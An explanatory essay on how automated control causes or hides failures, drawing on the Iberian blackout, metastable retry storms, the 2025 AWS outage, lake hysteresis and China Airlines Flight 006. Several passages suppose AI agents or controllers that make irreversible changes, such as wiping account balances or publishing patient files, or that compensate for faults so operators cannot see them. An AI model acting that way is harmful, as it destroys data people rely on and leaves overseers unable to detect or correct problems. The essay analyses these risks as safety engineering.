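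The trouble began with a different problem, an oscillation in the grid's power, voltage and frequency from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Damping is a measure of how quickly such an oscillation dies away, and at zero damping it continues indefinitely. Following an agreed protocol, operators in Spain and France reduced Spain's exports to France, switched in extra lines (11 of them in Spain), and changed how the direct-current link between the countries worked. Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* that damping rose from near zero to about 6% in the first episode and about 4% in the second.

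In August 1996, a power line in the western United States sagged into a tree, and losing that line and the next one cut the damping of an oscillation from about 8% to 2%. The oscillation later grew from 25 to 1,600 megawatts (MW) in about seventy seconds and blacked out much of the region. Several operators there have since adopted procedures for switching in lines when oscillations appear, but the effect of switching a line can be hard to guess. When Venkatasubramanian and colleagues removed each of the three lines between California and Oregon in a model of that grid, losing either of two lines cut the damping from 4.8% to about 2%, while losing the third made it negative, which means the oscillation would grow.

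The measures in Spain stopped the oscillations, but they also raised the voltage, because lines that carried less power produced more reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. They could reconnect the reactors only by hand, and at 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. The voltage on the main grid was then within limits, below 420 kilovolts (kV), and the oscillations had stopped, so anyone watching the screens could have thought the problem was solved.

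ENTSO-E, Power Magazine and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describe what followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | The voltage rises as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and cuts off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip, with a loss of 928 MW |
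| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

Most renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they produced, whatever the voltage was. Albustami and Taha (2025) estimate in *The Iberian Blackout* that when these plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorbed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) less reactive power. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 MVAr when it tripped. Each trip removed some absorption, which raised the voltage at other plants and made them trip. In the branching model, r was above 1 for the last seconds before the blackout.

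The main grid's voltage near Granada was only 417.9 kV when the transformer tripped. The protection device was measuring the voltage on the other side of the transformer, which was too high. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) explains that such a device can reach its limit while the main grid's voltage is still within limits. According to pv magazine, the operators also could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

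The final separation came 27 seconds after the Granada trip. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when there is too little generation, worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had planned for a power shortage, which lowers the frequency. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) points out that disconnecting customers can push the voltage up further.

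The panel found no single cause and did not say that the response to the oscillations caused the blackout. It also blamed several weaknesses in voltage control, including conventional plants that absorbed less reactive power than they should have. EPRI, a US research institute, was more critical of the operators. It counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control that morning, and concluded that the measures against the oscillations treated symptoms. The Spanish electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's work and had an interest in whose conduct was scrutinized. But the panel and EPRI agree that the grid had too little fast voltage control.

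That shortage resembles the missing spare capacity in Motter and Lai's model. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kV, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left almost no gap between an acceptable voltage and one that disconnected power plants. According to EPRI, the number of large plants scheduled to control voltage was also the lowest of 2025. One plant in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Gouverneur (2025) reports in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that the grid operator replaced it overnight, but decided after security assessments in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. A controller that trims reserves could make the same decision after running the same checks.

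The blackout is evidence both for automation and for caution about it. The panel recommended switching shunt reactors automatically because people were too slow, and a well-designed controller might have reconnected the reactors in time. But a controller designed only to damp the oscillations would probably have switched in the same lines.

### What the models leave out

The Iberian cascade spread differently from Motter and Lai's. In Spain, light loading helped to raise the voltage, and the failures spread through the loss of equipment that had been holding the voltage down. Albustami and Taha note that studies of cascades usually follow power as it moves from failed lines to others and overloads them. An engineer who simulated only overloads would have missed the danger in Spain.

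The evidence on cascade sizes is better. Kornbluth and colleagues report that Carreras, Dobson and others found a power law, which is a heavy-tailed distribution, in records of real blackouts. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data* (2018) reports another heavy-tailed distribution in a utility's records. However, there is little data on large blackouts, which matter most, because they are rare.

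Some simulations instead produced two groups of blackouts, very small and very large, with almost nothing in between. Kornbluth and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to spare capacity and partly to the order in which overloaded lines fail. In their model of the western US grid, the largest blackouts typically took out about 40% of the lines if all the overloaded lines failed at once. They took out about 6% if only the most overloaded line failed each time and the power then shifted to other lines. Real lines take time to heat up and sag, so the lower figure may be more realistic.

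Motter and Lai also assumed that electricity follows the shortest route, which it does not. This seems to matter less, because Kornbluth and colleagues got similar results from the shortest-route model and from one that used the physics of electrical current. The model of interdependent networks is a greater simplification, since every part depends completely on exactly one partner. Real control rooms have batteries and telephones, though backups can fail too. After the blackout, restoration was slower because voice communication failed at Spanish and Portuguese distribution companies and power plants.

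In all three models, parts fail according to fixed rules until the cascade stops. The models therefore leave out people who intervene and failures that sustain themselves after the trigger has gone. Real operators respond during a cascade, and an AI controller would respond much faster. It might lower r by shedding load in the right place. It might also treat each new reading as a separate problem and spread the trouble further, as the invented town's controller did when it raised the chlorine for both districts.

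## Why some changes cannot be undone

After a cascade stops, operators sometimes cannot return the damaged system to its earlier state. A change is irreversible if nobody can restore that state at an acceptable cost in the time available.

### Causes of irreversibility

The simplest cause is destroyed information. If an agent mistakenly adds 10 euros to every account in a database, someone can subtract the 10 euros, but if it sets every account to zero, nobody can work out the old balances from the new ones, because any earlier balances would have been replaced by the same zeros. Operators can restore them only from a copy or a record of past payments.

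Disclosure can be impossible to undo because other people may copy the data. An agent that puts a hospital's patient files on a public web page can take the page down a minute later, but it can't take back copies that other people have already made. The harm depends on what leaked. The hospital can make a leaked password useless by issuing a new one, but a patient's medical history can't be replaced.

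Physical and biological damage is permanent when nobody can repair or replace what was damaged. Suppose the controller in the invented town shuts a large valve too quickly. The moving water stops suddenly, and the jump in pressure, called water hammer, cracks an old main. Reopening the valve does not mend the pipe, but a repair crew can. If a resident dies of an infection from the contaminated water, no later action can undo the death.

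A change can also become permanent because other people have acted on it. If a pricing agent lists a 900-euro pump at 9 euros overnight, a shop assistant can correct the price in seconds the next morning. But by then, 400 customers might have ordered the pump, some might have cancelled orders elsewhere, and the warehouse might have shipped the first boxes. The shop can offer refunds or ask for the pumps back, but it can't put everyone back in the position they were in the evening before. Restoring the database from that evening's backup would make things worse, because it would also erase the genuine orders placed overnight.

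The slowest cause is the loss of alternatives. After a few good years under AI control, the town might sell its hand-operated valves for scrap and let the people who knew the network retire. It might then cancel the contract for the old control software, and the supplier might go out of business. Each decision saves money, and the town could still go back after the first one. Once it has made them all, switching off the controller would leave it without water until someone rebuilt a way to run the network.

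### Reversible for whom, and until when

One person may be able to undo a change that another cannot. Crane could not undo the deletion of PocketOS's data, but Railway could, because it held a snapshot that he could not access. An AI controller may likewise have permission to make a change but no means of reversing it. Its operators may be able to reverse the change if they find out soon enough.

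To undo a change, operators also need something to go back to that somebody saved or kept before the mistake. The table lists what that would be for each cause, and what ends the chance to use it.

| Cause | What keeps the change reversible | What closes the recovery window |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed information | A copy that the same deletion cannot reach | New data overwrites the old, or the backup expires |
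| Disclosure | A secret that its owner can replace | Somebody copies or uses it |
| Physical or biological damage | A spare part, or a way to stop the process early | The pipe cracks, or somebody drinks the water |
| Other people's actions | A delay before the change takes effect | The first person relies on it |
| Loss of alternatives | Old equipment, and staff who still practise using it | The town scraps the equipment, or the last person who knows it leaves |

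The time in which a change can still be undone can last seconds or years, and a hurried repair can shorten it. For example, someone who reinstalls a database on the same disk may overwrite deleted files that a specialist could have recovered.

Whether recovery has an "acceptable cost" also depends on how long the operator can wait. A small shop might spend a week rebuilding its records from emails and bank statements and reasonably call the loss reversible, but a hospital that needs its medication records tonight could not wait that long.

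### A failure that outlives its cause

Sometimes a system doesn't recover even though nothing is missing or broken and the original mistake has been fixed. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern "metastable failure", meaning a failure that sustains itself after its trigger has ended.

A common example is the retry storm, which *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in a small simulation. A server can answer 35 requests a step, and its clients normally send 30. If a request goes unanswered, the client resends it every four steps, which is sensible because messages do get lost. The server puts all requests, including repeats, in one queue and answers them in order of arrival.

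Suppose demand jumps to 100 requests (an illustrative figure) for one step, leaving 65 waiting. The server can process those in under two steps, so no client waits long enough to retry. Demand then returns to 30 a step, and the server uses its spare capacity of 5 a step to clear the queue in 13 steps.

If the surge lasts three steps, 195 requests are waiting when it ends. A new request then waits more than five steps, but its client sends a second copy after four. Before long, about 30 new requests and 30 copies arrive at every step, and the server can answer only 35 of the 60. The queue grows by about 25 a step even though demand is back to normal. Once the wait passes eight steps, clients send a third copy of each request, and the queue grows even faster.

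The server also does less useful work. Each request is ahead of its own copies in the queue, so the server has already answered the original by the time it reaches a copy. With one copy for every original, the server wastes half its effort. About 17 clients get their first answer in each step, while 30 new clients join the queue. Without retries, the server would have cleared the 195 requests in 39 steps.

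The system becomes overloaded when the queue holds roughly as many requests as the server can answer before clients start to retry, which is 35 × 4 = 140. This figure is approximate because it treats every request in the queue as equally old. Farahbakhsh and colleagues count the clients as having recovered at a much lower level, (35 − 30) × 4 = 20 unanswered requests. Twenty overdue requests, each sent again every four steps, add 5 requests a step, which is exactly the server's spare capacity, so below about 20 the server should be able to absorb every retry. Between 20 and 140, the outcome depends on how long the requests have already waited.

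*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server with even less spare capacity. The server could answer 10 requests a second on average and received 9.5. Clients retried after 9 seconds, up to three times. The load rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned to 9.5. Ten minutes later the queue was still full. The same rule of thumb puts the tipping point at 10 × 9 = 90 waiting requests, and the paper's own estimates range from about 65 to about 100.

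### Parts that help themselves and harm each other

The server and the clients both work as designed, and each acts to return to normal. To explain how they fail together, Farahbakhsh and colleagues measure how far each is from where it should be. The server's distance is the number of waiting requests beyond the 35 it can answer in one step, and the clients' distance is the number of unanswered requests above the cutoff of 20.

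Neither the server nor the clients move themselves further from normal. The server only shortens its own queue, and a client that retries does not add to the number of unanswered requests. But each retry lengthens the server's queue, and when the server answers a duplicate request, the number of unanswered requests does not fall. Each part can therefore push the other away from normal, or at least stop it from getting closer. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call a cycle of such influences a metastable fault.

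A system can contain such a fault for years without failing. The researchers prove that, under their model's assumptions, every metastable failure requires a metastable fault, but whether a fault leads to a failure depends on the order of events. If the server answered new requests before copies, the clients' list would shrink until the retries stopped. The clients could also wait longer after each failed attempt, giving the server time to catch up. Neither remedy requires more capacity. The usual emergency response is to turn customers away until the queue clears, which the researchers regard as treating the symptom.

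A metastable failure can look different from an overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at an unnamed gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where a program had to keep a minimum number of servers active. When a server stopped reporting, the program put it to sleep and woke an idle one to replace it. Then several servers crashed, and the rest became too busy to report on time, so the program put them to sleep too. Waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, so few servers were still working when the replacements started. The replacements became overloaded and stopped reporting as well. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed machines had recovered. The details come from the company's internal report, so outsiders can't check them.

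The researchers also describe a failure that began when an air conditioner broke down and a server overheated. A program that managed temperature put the server to sleep. A second program, which distributed work, treated the sleeping server as idle and gave it more to do, which kept it hot. This feedback loop passed through the temperature of the room, which software designers rarely include in their models.

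Neither case involved AI, as far as the accounts show. But an AI controller that restarts, replaces and reroutes things when their readings look bad does the same kind of job as those programs and could become part of a circle in the same way.

### Evidence from real outages

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) read hundreds of public incident reports for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attribute at least 4 of the 15 major outages at AWS over a decade to metastable failures. The outages they studied most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted just over three days. Retries sustained more than half of the failures.

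About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration, or bugs that had gone unnoticed. About 35% of the incidents involved a spike in demand. A wrong change by an AI agent would fall into the first group. Such a change often reduces a system's capacity without adding demand. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second drops to 600 while 700 are arriving. Clients retry, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the fault ends and the server can handle 1,000 again, it is still overloaded.

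The survey can't show what share of all failures are metastable, because companies publish reports mainly on severe outages. The reports also left out details, so the researchers had to use their judgement and marked several cases as only plausible. Still, the survey is good evidence that metastable failures occur outside simulations and account for some of the worst outages.

Huang and colleagues also explain that companies routinely accept this risk because it makes their systems much cheaper to run. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. If its operators add a cache, a fast store of recent answers, that handles 90% of requests, the same database can support 3,000 requests a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database gets ten times what it can handle, and the cache may be unable to refill because it gets its answers from the database.

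### Hysteresis

Alvaro and colleagues got their stuck server working again by cutting the load from 9.5 requests a second to 8. At 9.5, a healthy server normally stays healthy and a stuck one stays stuck for a long time, so the server's state depends on what happened to it earlier as well as on the current load. This is called hysteresis, and it means that going back to an old setting may not bring back the old state.

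In the 1960s, Lake Veluwe, a shallow lake in the Netherlands, had clear water, and underwater plants covered much of its bottom. Phosphorus from sewage works and farmland then made algae grow, which turned the water murky. In *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues analysed more than 30 years of measurements from the lake. The plants vanished when phosphorus rose above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and they came back only after it fell below 0.10.

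On a graph of murkiness against phosphorus, the line stays low as phosphorus rises to about 0.20, then climbs steeply. As phosphorus falls, the line stays high until phosphorus is below 0.10. The two paths form a loop, and in the middle of it the lake can be either clear or murky at the same phosphorus level. The table gives a simplified version.

| Phosphorus (mg per litre) | Lake while phosphorus rises | Lake while phosphorus falls |
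|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Clear | Clear |
| 0.15 | Clear | Murky |
| 0.25 | Murky | Murky |

The loop exists because each state maintains itself. Plants hold the sediment down and compete with algae for nutrients. Once the plants are gone, wind and bottom-feeding fish stir up the mud, and too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow back. *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes*, a modelling study, attributes the gap between the two switching points to the same kind of feedback and calculates that these points differ between types of lake.

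In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus flowing into Lake Veluwe by about two-thirds and began flushing the lake with cleaner water in winter. Phosphorus and algae soon fell to about a quarter of their peak, but stirred-up mud kept the water murky. Plants returned to the shallowest parts around 1990. Between 1993 and 1998 commercial fishing reduced the stock of bream, a bottom-feeding fish, from 120 kilograms per hectare to 40. The whole lake was clear again in 1996, seventeen years after the phosphorus cut.

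Ibelings and colleagues write that field data alone cannot prove the cause. A run of cold winters in the 1980s may have helped to end the algal blooms. The researchers also had to estimate how many plants grew in the lake in the early 1960s from counts of the birds that ate them.

Researchers dispute whether lakes in general have two stable states. Davidson, Sayer and Jeppesen, in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States and found that the idea did not help explain how much algae the lakes contained over several years. Their finding is compatible with what happened at Lake Veluwe, where the algae also responded quickly to the phosphorus cut, while the mud and plants responded more slowly.

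Undoing an AI's change to a setting may not undo its effect, as the lake shows. Phosphorus clouded the water, but cutting phosphorus was not enough to clear it, and the last step seems to have been catching fish. A controller trained only on how phosphorus clouds a lake would have had no basis for trying that, so it could have restored every setting in its log and still left the water murky.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

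AWS had a failure of this kind at its data centres in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes conventional automation and does not mention AI. The outage lasted from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. on 20 October, Pacific time, and among other effects disabled the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

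The failure began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find it through DNS, which translates a service's name into the numerical addresses of machines. These addresses change constantly as AWS adds and removes machines, so two kinds of program keep them up to date. A Planner writes new lists of addresses, which AWS calls plans, and three Enactors apply them. The Enactors run in separate locations so that the others can continue if one fails.

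Each Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the current one before it starts work. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through its list, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them and began deleting plans that were far out of date. At that moment the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one, because its initial check was now out of date. The other Enactor's clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, leaving DynamoDB's main address empty.

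Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes overlap in a particular order. Each step was reasonable on its own. Deleting old plans prevents clutter, and running three Enactors protects against the loss of one, but the race could not have happened with only one Enactor.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying further plans, so the automation could not repair the damage it had caused. Engineers repaired it instead, identifying the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. and restoring all the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

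By then the outage had also affected a second system, DropletWorkflow Manager, which keeps track of the physical servers that run the virtual computers AWS rents out. It holds a lease on each server and must renew it every few minutes through a check that depends on DynamoDB. During the two and a half hours without DynamoDB, leases gradually expired. Virtual computers that were already running kept working normally, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

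When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases across all of its servers at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout queued another attempt. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It is very similar to the retry storm, since the trigger was gone but the manager was still spending its capacity on attempts that expired before they finished.

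AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, and its engineers moved cautiously to avoid causing further trouble. After trying several other measures, they limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., about three hours after the original fault was repaired.

The backlog then moved to the system that gives each new virtual computer its network connection, which did not catch up until 10:36 a.m. Meanwhile, AWS was putting new machines into service before their connections were ready. Automatic health checks on the equipment that distributes network traffic alternated between failing and passing, even where the equipment was healthy. The extra load slowed the checking system, which triggered an automatic switchover that took working capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers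 turned off the automatic switchover, and the healthy equipment returned to service.

AWS has since disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it can fix the race condition and add protection against wrong plans. It is also building tests for the lease manager's recovery and a limit on how much capacity a failed health check can remove at once. AWS could switch the automation off only because it presumably had another way to manage the addresses.

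## How automatic control hides faults from operators

When the AWS automation failed, customers lost service almost at once, so the engineers knew something was wrong. A controller that works well can hide a fault by compensating for it. The usual readings stay normal while the fault grows, until the controller can no longer compensate. This is called masking, and it can happen without AI or any controller error.

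### A leak that the pumps make up for

Suppose a leak in a buried water main would lower the pressure by d units if the pumps kept running as before. For each unit the pressure falls below its target, the pumps automatically add 9 units of effort, and each unit of effort raises the pressure by one unit. If e is the shortfall that remains, the leak lowers the pressure by d and the pumps restore 9e, so e = d − 9e and e = d/10. The pressure gauge therefore shows only a tenth of the drop that the leak would otherwise cause.

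Suppose also that the pumps have only 9 units of effort to spare. A leak of 10 units uses all of it, and each further unit of leak lowers the pressure by a full unit.

| Size of leak (d) | Extra pump effort | Shortfall on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 11 | 9 | 2 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 |

If the pumps ran at a fixed speed, an alarm set at a shortfall of 2 would sound when the leak reached 2. With automatic control, it sounds when the leak reaches 11, after the pumps have used all their spare effort. Many real controllers hide even more, because they keep adding effort until the shortfall is zero. With one of these, the screen would show no shortfall until the leak exceeded 9.

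The crew may also get less warning. Say that dirty groundwater can enter the pipes once the shortfall reaches 5, and that the leak doubles in size every day. With fixed pumps, the alarm sounds at a leak of 2 and the danger begins at 5, which gives the crew about 32 hours. With automatic control, the alarm sounds at 11 and the danger begins at 14, about 8 hours later. The automatic pumps do postpone the danger by a day and a half, but that time is useful only if somebody knows there is a leak to repair. (If the leak grew by a steady one unit a day, the crew would have three days in either case.)

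A second fault is also more dangerous while the first is masked. If the leak had reached 10 units and a pump that supplies 3 of the 9 spare units then broke down, the shortfall would jump from 1 to 4, and the crew would probably blame the pump.

### Where the evidence goes

Until the pumps reach their limit, the shortfall in output and the pumps' extra effort add up to the size of the leak. If the pumps add 9 units of effort per unit of shortfall, a leak of 5 appears as a shortfall of 0.5 and an effort of 4.5. If they add 99 units instead, the same leak appears as a shortfall of 0.05 and an effort of 4.95. Better control therefore moves the evidence of a fault from the output, which operators usually watch, to the controller's effort, which they often don't.

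Esna Ashari and Feron (2018) note in *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* that feedback generally weakens a fault's visible effect, which makes faults harder to detect in a system under automatic control.

In this example, the crew can easily read the pumps' effort because it is a single number. An AI controller that runs pumps, valves and chlorine doses together could compensate for the leak by adjusting nine devices slightly, and each device might stay within its ordinary daily range. To notice this, the crew would have to know what the whole pattern of settings should look like on a normal day, and they may have no way of working that out if the controller is opaque.

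### Friedman's thermostat

Masking also spoils the records people would use to find a cause. The economist Milton Friedman compared a central bank that keeps prices stable to a thermostat, and economists now use the term "Friedman's thermostat" for a more general puzzle about evidence.

Suppose a thermostat holds a house at 20 degrees, and each unit of gas the boiler burns keeps the rooms two degrees warmer than the air outside. The boiler burns 10 units when it is 0 degrees outside, 6 at 8 degrees and 2 at 16 degrees, but the indoor temperature is 20 each time.

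Because the thermostat keeps the indoor temperature steady by burning more gas in cold weather, someone who knew nothing about boilers and had only these records could draw three false conclusions. That person would find no correlation between indoor temperature and either gas use or outdoor temperature, and might conclude that the boiler does not heat the house and that the weather does not affect the temperature indoors. The one strong correlation, between gas use and outdoor temperature, might suggest that burning gas makes the weather cold.

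When control is imperfect, the records can make an action appear to have the opposite of its real effect. In the town, an extra effort of 0.9 goes with a shortfall of 0.1, and an extra effort of 9 goes with a shortfall of 1. An analyst who took this for cause and effect would conclude that each unit of pumping lowers the pressure by a ninth of a unit, when pumping actually raises it by one unit. The ninth comes from the controller's rule, which adds 9 units of effort per unit of shortfall, so the analyst would have measured the controller's response to the pressure rather than the effect of pumping.

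More data of the same kind doesn't help, because ten years of smooth running would only give the analyst a very precise estimate of the wrong number. A town that hopes to diagnose faults from its logs could be misled, and an AI controller trained on another controller's logs could learn the same false relationship. Timing can help, because pressure drops slightly before the pumps respond, but a log that stores one average every five minutes may lose the order of events. Records from start-ups, breakdowns and periods of manual control are often more informative than records of normal running, because the usual controller wasn't cancelling the effects.

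### Why finding the cause may require a test

Closed-loop identification means working out how a system responds while its controller is still running. It requires the controller's action to change for some reason other than a disturbance in the system, and there are two ways to make that happen.

One way to learn what a control does is to look at changes made for a known, unrelated reason. Suppose it is 8 degrees outside and somebody in the house turns the thermostat up to 22 because a guest feels cold. Gas use rises from 6 units to 7 and the rooms warm by two degrees, which shows the effect of one more unit of gas. This is a good natural test because the guest's comfort has nothing to do with the weather or the boiler. The town's water system has fewer such opportunities. It might pump less when electricity is expensive, but electricity prices tend to rise at the same hours as water use,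 so the two effects would be hard to separate.

The second is a deliberate test signal. Suppose the crew sees a shortfall of 0.5 and an effort of 4.5. A leak of 5 would explain these readings, but so would worn pumps that deliver only half of what the controller commands, on an evening when ordinary demand lowers the pressure by 2.75. The crew would have to dig up a road to fix the leak, but only repair a pump in the other case. To tell the two apart, the crew adds one unit of effort to whatever the controller is commanding.

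| | Leak, healthy pumps | No leak, pumps at half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall before the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total effort before the test | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Rise in pressure during the test | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Rise in total effort during the test | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The test distinguishes the two faults because the pressure rises by as much as the total effort does if the pumps are healthy, but by only half as much if they are worn. The changes are tiny, though, because the controller cancels most of the extra unit. If the sensors fluctuate by 0.2, the crew would not see the changes unless they made the test much larger or repeated it many times.

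Noom, Soloviev and colleagues (2024) warn in *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* that a method that only watches a system can overlook faults, because a feedback-controlled system may produce normal data while something in it is broken. Their method automatically tests the system with input signals. It assigns a probability to each candidate model, such as one for a healthy system and one for each fault. After every measurement, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, then chooses the next test signals, within set limits, to reduce the chance of picking the wrong model.

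The idea of choosing tests in this way is several decades old but not widely used, which Noom and colleagues attribute mainly to the amount of computation required. An earlier method took 7.5 hours to compute its inputs for just three simple candidate models and three possible inputs. The method Noom and colleagues propose needs less computation, but they tested it only in simulation.

Even with faster computers, operators would still have reasons to refuse a test. A test disturbs a service that appears to be working. It uses energy and spare effort, which may be the only thing holding the pressure up. If a fault is present, the test might make it worse, and the person who approved it would have to answer for the result, while nobody is likely to be blamed for not running a test. When the pumps are already at their limit, the crew can only test by pumping less, which lowers the pressure for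 customers during what may be an emergency. These objections are sensible, but they make operators least likely to run a test when the controller is hiding the most.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board when its outer right engine lost power. The plane was at about 41,000 feet, some 300 nautical miles from San Francisco. It had an ordinary autopilot and no AI. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

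With less thrust on the right, the plane tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally correct this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could not use it. The autopilot could hold the right wing up only by turning the control wheel to the left, by at most 22.9 degrees.

| Time | Control wheel | The plane |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | Near the centre | Three engines speed up and the fourth lags behind |
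| 10:12:30 | About 7° left | Nearly level, banked slightly left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | Still banked only about 3° left, and losing speed |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the limit | Starts to roll slowly right |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Wings level |
| 10:14:33 | At the limit | Banked 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left, as the captain disconnects the autopilot | Banked 64° right, nose below the horizon |

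In the next 33 seconds the plane fell more than 10,000 feet and rolled all the way over. The captain got it under control at about 9,500 feet and landed in San Francisco. Two people had serious injuries, and large pieces of the tail had broken off.

The movement of the plane's control wheel was the equivalent of the pumps' effort. For two and a half minutes the plane stayed almost level while the wheel moved steadily towards its limit. The attitude indicator, which shows a plane's pitch and bank, gave little cause for concern, and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees in almost three minutes. According to the NTSB, the wheel and the falling airspeed were the only signs in the cockpit that the control problem was getting worse. The captain was looking at the airspeed. He wasn't holding the wheel, and pilots did not normally include it in their scan of the instruments.

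The autopilot was holding the plane straight by rolling it, without any rudder, which made it slip sideways through the air. The NTSB explained that this adds drag and makes the loss of speed worse. At lower speed the autopilot needed to turn the wheel further for the same effect, so its correction was helping to use up the wheel travel it had left.

When the captain took over, he had seconds to understand a situation that had developed over more than three minutes. The flight recorder shows the wheel first turning right, in the direction of the roll, and the NTSB concluded that his actions probably made things worse. The plane then entered cloud, and because the first fault had been hidden from the crew, they diagnosed others that did not exist. They believed that the attitude indicators had failed, although the NTSB found no support for this. The flight engineer also believed that the other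 three engines had stopped, but they were running at low thrust and still supplying electrical power, which stopped engines could not have done.

The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". The NTSB also considered fatigue, since it was after two in the morning in Taipei, but concluded that the evidence did not support this explanation.

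The captain can reasonably be blamed, because his training manual told him to use the rudder to bring the wheel back to the centre and then take the autopilot off. The same engine had also lost thrust on two other flights that week, and those crews restarted it at a lower altitude and carried on. But blaming him alone doesn't explain why a qualified pilot with more than three minutes to act saw no reason to look at the bank angle. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes how the cockpit's displays convey what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but the flight still gets into trouble. On Flight 006, a warning at half the wheel's range would have come at least half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit.

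### Eighteen aviation incidents

One accident from 1985 can't show whether the pattern is general. Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents in 2025, and *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) lists their findings. Woods, who studies how people and automation work together, calls the method "automation centered process tracing". It follows each event through time to see where the people's actions, the machines' actions and the real situation stopped matching, and how those mismatches were resolved.

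Rayo and colleagues found that automated systems can hide the misbehaviour or wrong settings of other automated systems. Something similar could happen in the invented town if one program ran the pumps and another dosed the chlorine. If the pump program left water standing too long in a tank, the chlorine program would raise the dose, and the chlorine readings would look fine while the pump program kept making the same mistake.

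They also found that when one automated system compensates for another, it can put an aircraft into unusual states that are even harder for crews to recover from. Difficulty managing the automation can also lead to "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control". On Flight 006, for example, the captain took over from the autopilot at a bank of 64 degrees.

Crews may be unable to tell which system is misbehaving because the cues they receive are ambiguous or unreliable, or because too many alerts hide the one that matters. Hard-to-see connections between systems can also cause a backup that the designers thought was independent to fail along with the system it was meant to replace.

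The findings show what automation can do, but not how often it does it. Rayo and colleagues studied events that had gone wrong, so their sample would not include flights that landed safely after automation quietly compensated for a fault. The eighteen events also involved aircraft automation, and Woods extends the lessons to AI agents. Extending them seems reasonable for masking, because masking depends on feedback and not on how the controller reaches its decisions.

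### The case for masking

People want automatic control to hide disturbances. Residents of the town want steady pressure whether or not a pipe is leaking, and an aircraft that exposed its passengers to every gust would be worse. The autopilot on Flight 006 kept the plane level for two and a half minutes after the engine first lagged, and a well-prepared crew could have used that time to apply the rudder and descend. Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, analysed 496 incidents from NASA's collection of safety reports and notes that pilots mostly rate automation positively and that accident rates are falling. Accident rates have many causes, but the decline is evidence against any claim that masking makes automated aircraft more dangerous overall. Hörhager adds that automation can increase pilots' workload and reduce their awareness in critical situations, which are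 the situations where the automation has just stopped being able to hide the fault.

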